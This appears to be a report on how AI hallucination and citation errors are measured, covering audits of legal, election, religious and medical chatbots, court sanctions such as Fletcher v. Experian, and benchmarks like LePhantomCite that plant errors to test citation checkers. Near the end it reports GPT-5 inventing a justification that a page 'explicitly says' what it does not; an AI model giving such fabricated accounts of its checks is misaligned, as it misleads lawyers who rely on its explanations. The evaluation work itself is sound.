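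Thomson Reuters had a stronger case when it objected that the first version of the audit, in 2024, covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which it said wasn't designed for general legal research. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool and hadn't received it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, although it also gave more accurate answers.

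The company also said that its own tests, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy. Both this figure and the audit's 42% could be correct. A tool that answers 90% of routine questions and 30% of difficult ones correctly would score 42% on a test in which four-fifths of the questions are difficult. But outsiders can't check a figure from private tests, which is why Magesh and colleagues call on vendors to support public benchmarking.

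### Voting rules in ten states

An audit can use a stricter answer key for election rules than for legal research, because a state authority publishes the deadlines and requirements. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) used such a key in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation and extremism. They asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether one can vote by mail, and the other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

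For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote full answers from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes. A language model then compared each response with this key and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts assigned the final grades by hand. These are the shares of accurate and complete answers:

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
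| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Across all models, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The study's estimate that 12% could have seriously misled a voter counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers. But its rubric defines an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or being turned away at the polls. By that definition, more than a quarter of the English answers could have kept someone from casting a valid vote. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth because some of the omissions were minor, but the rubric doesn't separate those from the serious ones.

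Many of the outdated answers would have been right a few years ago. For Pennsylvania, every model produced the incorrect claim in at least one language that a missing or incorrect date on the outer envelope could by itself invalidate a mail ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. For Arizona, all the models except Gemini gave the deadline for fixing a signature problem as five business days after the election. The rule for 2026 is five calendar days, so a voter who relied on those answers could miss the deadline.

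The share of accurate and complete answers was 55% in Spanish, 16 points lower than in English. About two-thirds of the gap came from answers that were accurate but omitted something a voter needed. When the question was whether one can vote by mail, 77% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the gap.

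The grading adds some uncertainty to these rates. Analysts independently re-graded 300 responses, but the methods section doesn't give how often the grades agreed. They also re-read the answers whose English and Spanish grades differed most, to check that the answers differed as much as the grades. Checking only the largest differences is more likely to shrink a gap than create one, so this step doesn't cast doubt on the finding about Spanish.

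The models did much better with the leading questions, rejecting the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked 5% of its work, or about 30 answers, and judged it 92% to 100% accurate. Even a perfect score on 30 answers would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, so small differences between models on these questions mean little.

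The audit measures correctness more than faithfulness. The researchers sorted citations by type of website but didn't grade whether each cited page supported the answer. The type of website was a poor guide to accuracy. Government sites made up 95% of citations from GPT-5.5 and 38% from Gemini, the two most accurate models. Having no citations was a much better warning sign, since only a third of those answers were complete.

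### What voters type into a search box

The consultancy Dewey Digital carried out a second audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, taking its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The audit covers seven products and 63 close races in the 2026 midterm elections. Gardner (2026) summarises it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, and McQue (2026) brought it to a wider public through NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

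In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The project had collected 151,872 answers by then, but these rates come from the sample, so that total doesn't indicate how precise they are.

Across the seven products, 13.9% of answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, but hardly any of the products had a rate close to that figure. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, the other four averaged about 7%.

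The rate is close to the 12% of English answers that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit found outdated or inaccurate. That is mildly reassuring, but the two audits used different questions, states, months and products. They also classified errors differently. De la Fuente and colleagues treated every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading, while Dewey Digital treated fewer than half of such answers that way.

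Both audits found that the tools served users worse in Spanish, though in different ways. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish answers to voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English answers to the same questions. A Spanish-speaking voter who gets no answer isn't misled, but still has to find the deadline elsewhere.

### The app or the developer interface

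Researchers can type questions into a chatbot's website or send them through an API, which lets a program query the model. The API makes it practical to ask thousands of questions, but it may lack the instructions and safeguards that a company adds to its own app.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the October results, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research went through an API. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

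The objection is plausible because Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice, and a test through an API might not include that change. The reply is also relevant, but "comparable" could refer to wording, sources or accuracy, and only comparable accuracy would settle the dispute.

The other election audit can't settle this question either. Claude again scored well below ChatGPT, but de la Fuente and colleagues also used an API for every model except Meta's, which they list as a limitation. They collected Meta's answers by hand from the consumer chatbot because Meta offered no comparable API. Meta's model, Muse Spark, still had the lowest score in both languages, so testing the consumer product doesn't guarantee a high score.

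A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could put the same 200 questions to the website and the API on the same day, shuffle the answers and have raters grade them without knowing where each came from. If Claude's error rate were 33% through the API and 20% on the website, 200 questions would be enough to detect the difference.

Auditors can also recruit users. CyberScoop reports that the nonprofit States United Democracy Center had people in six swing states submit answers from ChatGPT's free tier and Google's AI search. Some of the Google accounts had a history of visiting election-sceptical websites, a condition that an API test would not include. Across the nearly 1,000 responses, the products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, according to the center.

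### How the choice of questions moves the rate

None of these audits used a random sample of the questions people ask, so each error rate describes only the questions tested. Magesh and colleagues included questions designed to expose weaknesses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue chose states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute, and it warns against reading its results as a national average. The choice of states matters because about 7% of the answers about Georgia were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% of those about Ohio.

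Autocomplete suggestions come closer to real use, but they reflect the short phrases people type into search engines, whereas people often tell a chatbot about their situation. The suggestions can't reproduce, for example, a follow-up question from a voter who has moved house and lost her driving licence.

Asking about a rule directly can also make a tool look better than it is. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it by verifying the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. A voter who doesn't know the rule exists will ask a broader question. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the alternative.

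Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, came closest to testing chatbots as people ordinarily use them. They wrote 50 everyday questions about Islam, such as what to do after missing a prayer or whether music is allowed, and gave them to participants in Australia and the United Kingdom. The participants could use any chatbot, free or paid, and phrase their requests as they liked.

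This freedom makes the answers realistic but weakens comparisons. If Claude's answers discuss the schools of Islamic law in more detail than ChatGPT's, the cause could be the model, a paid subscription or a participant who asked for more detail. The researchers suggest that the last of these may explain why the Australian answers on ritual washing were more detailed than the British ones. They also base their conclusions on only 25 questions, from the five of ten question sets that had complete responses.

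### Missing references and invented ones

Akbar and colleagues rated the chatbots' performance on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations of the Qur'an scored about 4.4 and explanations of hadiths about 3.0. Answers to questions of Islamic law scored 2.1, partly because the chatbots tended to merge the positions of different schools or present a disputed ruling as settled.

The researchers conclude that the chief weakness is a lack of traceable evidence rather than fabrication, and they describe possible invented citations as rare. Answers commonly cited a hadith without its number or attributed an opinion to "scholars" without naming any. They frequently gave only the name of a collection, such as *Sahih al-Bukhari*, which contains thousands of hadiths.

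The first half of this conclusion has better evidence than the second. The researchers' labels "common" and "rare" aren't counts, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Their category for possible invention also consists of references that looked authentic but lacked enough information to trace, and many of the hadiths without numbers would fit that description. If a chatbot writes only "The Prophet said", a rater has to search the collections for the wording to find out whether the hadith exists, so an invented text can go unnoticed.

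The specialists who prepared the IslamicEval data did check the wording and found many incorrect hadiths, but they tested only small models. The chatbots in the later audit are much more capable, and many can search the web, so it is plausible that they invent hadiths far less often. Looking up every hadith they quoted would show the actual rate. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that users often can't trace what these chatbots attribute to the Prophet.

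### Source text or expert opinion

When raters decide whether an answer is misleading, harmful or unbalanced, the error rate depends partly on who does the rating, because these judgments require much more discretion than comparing a deadline with an official notice.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 audit that counted an answer as inaccurate if a majority of expert testers rated it inaccurate. About half of the answers were. In one, Meta's Llama 2 said that Californians can vote by text message, which any official voting guide would contradict. In another, Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue". The testers objected because the answer didn't mention that several official reviews had upheld the result, an omission that an audit of stated facts alone would have missed.

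Adding criteria to an audit can sharply raise the failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on tests of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by the company Forum AI. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when bias and the choice of sources also counted. More than half of the answers therefore failed without containing a factual error. Both figures are useful, but readers who see only the 90% may assume that chatbots get nearly every fact about elections wrong.

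Medical audits often need expert opinion because no single guideline covers everything a patient may ask. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That share isn't a rate of unfaithfulness, because an answer can be highly problematic if it contradicts a guideline, omits a warning or accurately repeats a bad source. Comparing it with the share of unsupported claims in SourceCheckup would require regrading the answers against their sources.

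Expert opinion is still the right standard for some questions that a written rule can't settle, such as whether advice about grief or guilt suits the person who asked. But when experts disagree about the answer itself, as they do about music in Islam, readers can't tell from a single grade whose view the chatbot failed to match.

### Different answers on different days

A chatbot may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random and search tools may find different pages. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested how much this matters by asking several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff wrote benchmark answers and graded the responses by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

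Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. A few answers, however, were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations, a more consistent error that repeating the question would not correct.

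Auditors who ask each question only once can't distinguish consistent errors from intermittent ones. Suppose one chatbot always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, and another has a 20% chance of getting any question wrong on any given day. Both would score about 80%. Users could learn which topics to avoid with the first chatbot, but they would never know when to trust the second. If someone asked the second chatbot the same question on two days, there would be a 32% chance that exactly one answer would be wrong.

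The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked each question once and describes the differences between the models as indicative. Each model answered 150 ordinary questions in each language, so a score near 64% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, assuming the answers are independent. The order of the four weakest models in English, which scored between 61% and 66%, could therefore be due to chance, as could GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini. The gap of more than 20 points between GPT-5.5 and those four models is far too large to be due to chance.

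### How soon the results age

*Hallucination-Free?* tested its tools in 2024, so its rates describe products that are more than two years old. Its distinction between wrong answers and unsupported ones is still useful, but a law firm choosing software today needs new numbers. The election results go out of date even faster. De la Fuente and colleagues collected answers in mid-June 2026 and note that the companies might still adjust their products before the November vote.

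The correct answers can also change. Arizona's limit of five calendar days for fixing a signature applies only to elections from 2024 to 2026. Unless the legislature extends it, the answer that raters marked as outdated in June could become correct again for the next federal election. Anyone who reuses the questions therefore has to recheck the answer key as well as the chatbots.

An audit's results can become outdated when companies change their tools in response. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, tested chatbots on the 1 September 2024 elections in the German states of Thuringia and Saxony and sent its findings to the companies. It then checked for changes using Brandenburg's election on 22 September. By then, Microsoft's answers had changed, but Google's and OpenAI's had not.

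## Citation errors found in court filings and clinical guidelines

Audits measure how a tool answers questions that researchers choose, whereas real documents contain the errors that people failed to catch. Court filings are the best-studied example because judges often record what went wrong.

### How researchers collect the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was. His public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, and he doesn't try to cover fake citations in general.

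Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the AI tool, the kinds of false material and the penalty. Counts of cases are more reliable than counts of false citations, because the number of false citations in a case can be hard to determine. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first such case to attract wide attention, lists ten fabricated authorities, but its summary mentions "at least six" non-existent decisions. A federal appeals court later put the number at seven.

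Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The entries seem fairly accurate. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, published a hand review of 117 American entries about lawyers. The reviewer removed only three, two because they involved people without lawyers and one because it was a duplicate.

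Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who tested eight generations of ChatGPT, counted filings instead of decisions and found more than 1,000 with fabricated citations. They merged their own research with Charlotin's data, so the two totals aren't independent. A British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

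### Are the cases becoming rarer?

When Bloomberg Government published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November. The Princeton graph of filings also rises steadily, but it shows a cumulative total, which can't fall.

Robert reports that the quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases by 23 November and would end with about 200 at that pace. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

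Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) recorded 2,184 cases in the database as updated on 10 October. The total then grew by 150 in about six weeks, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must come from earlier quarters. The third quarter would match the first if he found another 86 decisions from it.

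### From a brief to a sanction

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, shows how long an error can take to reach the database. In a lawsuit over an identity theft, the trial judge had ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to pay about $33,000 of his opponents' legal fees for failing to investigate the claims. The lawyer appealed, and another lawyer at his firm filed a reply brief answering the other side's arguments.

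About three months later, in December 2025, the court ordered her to explain why it shouldn't punish her. It listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. In one quotation, attributed to *Fox v. Vice*, the Supreme Court supposedly told courts to judge whether a case was frivolous when it was filed, regardless of what emerged later. The brief also described *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanction, when the decision upheld one.

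The lawyer replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. When the judges asked more questions, she named several legal databases. The judges read the case summaries on the free ones and found none of the false quotations. She eventually admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. In February 2026 the court found that AI had written much or all of the brief, that she hadn't checked it, and that her answers had been misleading. It fined her $2,500.

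None of the 21 items on the court's list was an invented case, so a program that checked only whether each cited case existed would have found nothing wrong with the brief. Elrod writes that false quotations and statements attributed to real cases are now a common form of the problem and are harder to recognise than fake cases.

### Why the counts are not error rates

The number of cases in the database depends on three quantities:

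cases recorded = AI-assisted filings × share with hallucinated material × share of those that a court catches and discusses

The number of cases Charlotin records can't by itself show how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinated material, because it also depends on how many such filings are made and what share of the faulty ones courts catch. For example, 400 cases in a quarter could come from 100,000 AI-assisted filings by lawyers and litigants, if 2% contained hallucinated material and courts caught a fifth of those. The same 400 could come from a million filings with an error rate one-fifth as high, 0.4%, if courts caught a tenth of the faulty ones.

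Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares the database with roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 and calculates a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio warns that this counts only the errors somebody caught. The rate also can't be used to estimate how often AI makes mistakes, because the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI.

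KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. If that share is anywhere near typical, AI-assisted filings are very common and the recorded cases are a tiny fraction of them. But signs of AI use aren't proof, and the complaint that opens a lawsuit usually cites far less case law than a brief.

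The share of errors that courts catch is equally uncertain. An opponent with a Westlaw subscription can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find that it has been misread. Some lawsuits settle before anyone checks the citations. If models now invent fewer cases but misquote real ones more often, the number of recorded errors could fall even though just as many filings contain them.

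Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made or how closely judges read them, so the counts don't show that lawyers are more careful. The database also can't be used to rank AI tools, because about 79% of the lawyers' entries list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

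Without a denominator, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Elrod cites Charlotin's count of 239 cases involving American lawyers and says the problem is "getting worse—not better". Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Elrod was writing before the quarterly decline, but the two also seem to be judging different things. A few hundred cases are a small share of all litigation, but they are still a nuisance for the judges who have to untangle them.

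### More citations to check

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden on courts could grow even if models made fewer errors. A judge who doesn't know which citations are wrong has to check all of them:

checking time = filings × citations per filing × time per citation

The time needed to check a brief's citations depends on how many there are, not on the error rate. Suppose an older model writes a brief with 20 citations and gets 5% wrong, while a newer one writes 40 and gets 2.5% wrong. Each brief contains one wrong citation on average, but the second takes twice as long to check.

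The evidence is strongest for the number of citations, which rose with newer ChatGPT models in the Princeton experiment. Obscure cases also take longer to verify, but the 2024 models cited the most obscure ones, so the experiment doesn't show that newer models will cite increasingly obscure cases. The growth in filings is a prediction that Liu and colleagues base on the Jevons paradox, the observation that making something cheaper to use can increase total consumption. They expect cheaper drafting to produce more filings.

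When filers don't check their citations, opponents, law clerks and judges have to. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note that 633,000 civil cases were pending in 2025. Many people without lawyers can't afford a commercial legal database, which makes it hard for them to check citations. In Canada, where a free service covers all jurisdictions, one tribunal observed that verifying a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

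The argument assumes that someone has to check every citation. If errors became rare enough, a judge could check a few and trust the rest, but the models tested fabricated citations far too often for that. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate of 6.57%, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one fabrication, assuming the errors are independent. Better software could also reduce the time needed to check each citation, so the total checking time might fall despite the extra filings.

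### Misreported sources in clinical guidelines

An AI error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes. A model that misrepresents its sources in 2% of citations would make a guideline worse if it replaced people who do so in 0.5% of theirs, and better if it replaced people who do so in 4%.

Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from medicine in *Med-V1*. Med-V1 is a small language model that grades how well an article supports a statement, from −2 for strong contradiction to +2 for strong agreement. The researchers, most of them at the US National Library of Medicine, collected 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single source, and gave Med-V1 each statement along with its source's title and abstract.

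| Med-V1's verdict | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 24.4% |
| Partial support | 29.8% |
| Neither support nor contradiction | about 41% |
| Partial contradiction | 3% |
| Strong contradiction | 2% |

Two annotators then reviewed 100 of the suspected contradictions, half partial and half strong, and confirmed 32 as misattributions. The rest included badly extracted statements, mistakes by Med-V1 and cases the annotators couldn't settle from the abstract alone. Of the 32 errors, 17 concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline claimed that leg exercises before knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over that period.

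Med-V1 flagged about 2,700 statements. If roughly a third are real misattributions, the guidelines contain almost 900, or about 1.5% of the statements checked. This estimate is probably too low, because the annotators didn't look for contradictions that Med-V1 had missed or review the many statements that the cited abstract neither supported nor contradicted. A misattributed statement may still be true, since the annotators compared it only with the source it cited.

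This 1.5% is not comparable to the share of unsupported claims in AI answers, which usually includes claims that the source doesn't address. Jin and colleagues also used Med-V1 to grade medical answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and counted a claim as hallucinated unless its source at least partially supported it. With ordinary citation styles, 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's claims and 45% to 53% of GPT-5's were hallucinated. By the same rule, 45.8% of the guideline statements would count as hallucinated, which is within both ranges.

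Med-V1 rated almost half of the citations in published guidelines as bad. The true share is likely lower, because the supporting detail was probably often in the full article, which Med-V1 didn't see. The models' rates may be inflated for the same reason, and a reader would have little reason to suspect this without the guidelines for comparison. The comparison still doesn't show that GPT-5 cites as accurately as guideline authors do. The models' rates exclude every citation that the researchers couldn't match to a PubMed article, which was between 17% and 55% of the total depending on the citation style, and the answers covered only 40 questions.

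### Mistakes in briefs from before 2022

Lawyers made citation errors before they had language models. To build a test for citation checkers, Liu and colleagues took excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in some of them. Their checker, which used GPT-5, also flagged passages they hadn't altered. When they reviewed these passages, they found 17 errors that were already in the briefs.

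Seven of the errors were misspelled case names, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*, three were wrong volume numbers, two were wrong page numbers and five were misquotations. Most were harmless, but one brief quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when the opinion's actual words were "so abstract and sweeping". The researchers left three other citations unresolved because they couldn't find the cases but weren't confident that the cases didn't exist.

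These 17 errors can't be used to calculate an error rate. The researchers checked only passages that GPT-5 had flagged, and only for suspected non-existent cases, wrong names and misquotations, so they would have missed most misread judgments. They also chose appeal briefs for their high quality, and ordinary trial court filings may well contain more mistakes. The guideline study is limited because its articles run to 2025, so AI may have helped write some of the later ones.

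Lawyers misspelled names and misquoted opinions long before ChatGPT, so some of these errors in an AI-assisted brief might have occurred anyway. But Liu and colleagues describe invented cases as "exceedingly rare" before generative AI. A reader can usually trace a misspelled case but not an invented one.

A study of scientific papers shows a better way to measure these errors. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including papers from before language models came into wide use. Non-existent references rose sharply afterwards, to a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025. The audit didn't rely on readers to report errors, so it can measure the error rate and compare it with the rate before language models. Researchers could do the same with a random sample of briefs from 2019 and 2026, although the federal courts' official records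 system charges by the page.

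## Testing automated checkers with planted errors

To test a checker, researchers plant errors in sound texts. This takes less work than checking a random sample of real briefs, which would show how often citations are wrong, but only after someone had read every cited judgment. The researchers change one detail in a text and record the change. For example, if they replace "offer" with "consider" in an accurate quotation from the invented Norland guideline, they know the new quotation is wrong without needing a doctor to write a reference answer. They then run the checker on a mix of altered and unaltered texts, and count how many errors it finds and how many sound texts it flags.

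*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tests hallucination detectors with planted errors and gives practical reasons for doing so. Errors that models make on their own are fairly rare and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are expensive to label. Researchers who plant errors can produce as many of each kind as they need and know exactly where each one is.

### What a fair test needs

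A test needs sound texts as well as altered ones, because otherwise a checker that flags everything would get a perfect score. The sound texts also have to resemble the altered ones. If all the wrong citations pointed to obscure cases and all the right ones to landmark cases, a checker could do well just by flagging obscure cases.

Planted errors should be like those that models and people make, and each change has to make the text wrong. For example, moving a citation from page 514 to page 511 creates no error if the court made the same point on both pages.

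The checker should also get credit only if it identifies the planted error. Suppose that error is a changed verb in the Norland quotation, and the checker flags the quotation for a wrong dose. It has missed the changed verb and raised a false alarm about the dose, but a simple count of flagged texts would record a success.

### Five kinds of wrong citation

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test checkers of American legal citations. They based its five types of error on mistakes in real court filings.

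| Type of error | Original | Altered version | Number in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 | 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 |
| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
| Wrong pincite | 830 F.3d at 514 | 830 F.3d at 511 | 177 |
| Misquotation | "specifically falls within those carve-outs" | "specifically resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
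| Misrepresented content | "These rules" cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge. | "Any private policies" cannot support such a claim under Kansas law. | 416 |

Of the set's 1,300 entries, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs, half of them with planted errors. The other 300 are statements of what a case held, which language models wrote for an earlier study. The entries contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong.

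A program inserted the simpler errors. For a non-existent citation, it combined a made-up reporter (a series of published decisions) with random volume and page numbers. For a wrong case name, it swapped in the name or the reporter citation of another real case. For a wrong pincite, it chose a different page between the start of the opinion and the correct page. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote the misquotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms. It also changed the meaning of the holdings. A second expert reviewed 40 of the labels for misrepresented content and agreed with 95% of them.

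When the program invented a citation or changed a case name, it made the same change throughout the brief. Otherwise a checker could have spotted the error by comparing two mentions of the case, without looking anything up. The wrong and right citations refer to equally well-known cases.

All the briefs date from before 2022, because later ones might already contain fabricated citations that the researchers would have labelled as sound. They still contained the 17 human errors that GPT-5's flags revealed. The researchers corrected the labels for those errors, but they reviewed only GPT-5's flags. If another model flagged a human error that GPT-5 had missed, that flag would still count as a false alarm, which gives GPT-5 a slight advantage.

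The 300 model-written holdings contain the models' own errors rather than planted ones. The earlier study had labelled a holding as hallucinated if two model outputs disagreed, and the outputs agreed for 115 of the 300. When Liu and colleagues checked all 300 in Westlaw, only 42 were correct, so at least 73 of those 115 were consistent but wrong. These holdings make the errors more realistic, but so few are correct that a checker that flagged every holding would be right 86% of the time.

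### What the checkers caught

The researchers ran the checkers on 390 of the entries. Each model could look up citations in CourtListener, read opinions and search the web, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools.

| Score | GPT-5 with search tools | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
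| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Recall by type: non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% |

With search tools, GPT-5 found a larger share of the errors than any other checker, up from 58.2% without them, but three in five of its flags were wrong. If the 390 entries have the same share of errors as the full set, GPT-5 raised about one false alarm per excerpt, compared with one for every six excerpts for Claude Code. Ordinary briefs contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, so a smaller share of either checker's flags would be right in practice.

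The perfect score on non-existent citations probably exaggerates GPT-5's ability. There is no reporter called "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a checker with some knowledge of legal citations could reject the table's example without searching. Models usually invent more plausible citations, like the "995 F.2d 348" that ChatGPT gave for a case with a different name.

The recall figures also include errors found for the wrong reason. The checkers only had to list suspicious text, and a listed passage counted as a match if it contained the planted error or was part of it. If GPT-5 listed "830 F.3d at 511" because it couldn't find the case, it would still get credit for catching the wrong page number.

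GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps to check each excerpt, or roughly four per citation. It used all 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, partly because it often repeated searches that had already failed. Those excerpts account for more than a third of the errors it missed. At roughly four steps per citation, the longest brief the researchers collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take over 4,000 steps.

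### The effect of closed databases

Missing data caused some of the mistakes. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the page numbers of many are available only through Westlaw and LexisNexis. Of the opinions that the checkers retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, so the checkers couldn't use them to verify a pincite.

The test entries also include 132 correct citations that aren't in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as wrong. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 in other ways, such as by finding another opinion that cited the same case.

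Real fabrications can include Westlaw numbers too. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania case as 2019 WL 1396975, a number that belongs to a federal decision from New York. Liu and colleagues altered only citations they could find in CourtListener. Their test therefore measures how often a checker rejects sound citations that are missing from the free database, but provides little evidence of how often it accepts false ones.

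### The right case at the wrong page

Missing page numbers can't be the only reason for the poor results on pincites. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page, and the models still accepted many citations to the wrong page.

The test uses real citations from two datasets, with about 2,000 from court opinions and 750 from briefs. It covers only citations that directly support a legal claim. Verma planted errors at three levels of difficulty:

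- Easy errors replace the citation with one to a case from an unrelated document.
- Medium errors replace it with another case cited earlier in the same document. Only the court opinions have these.
- Hard errors keep the case and change the page.

The model read the paragraph and the cited text, then decided whether the text supported the claim. All fourteen model configurations caught at least 93% of the easy errors, and on court opinions they caught 74% to 93% of the medium ones. They did much worse on the hard errors, as these five show:

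| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | Sound citations flagged, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | Sound citations flagged, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

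GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but only because it flagged so much. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

One error that GPT-5 missed was in a citation for the securities-law rule that courts must read a company's statements in context. The correct citation is to page 364 of a case about a Donald Trump casino. Verma changed it to page 371, which describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, although it doesn't. GPT-5 invented a justification like this for about two-thirds of the errors it missed. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably find it convincing.

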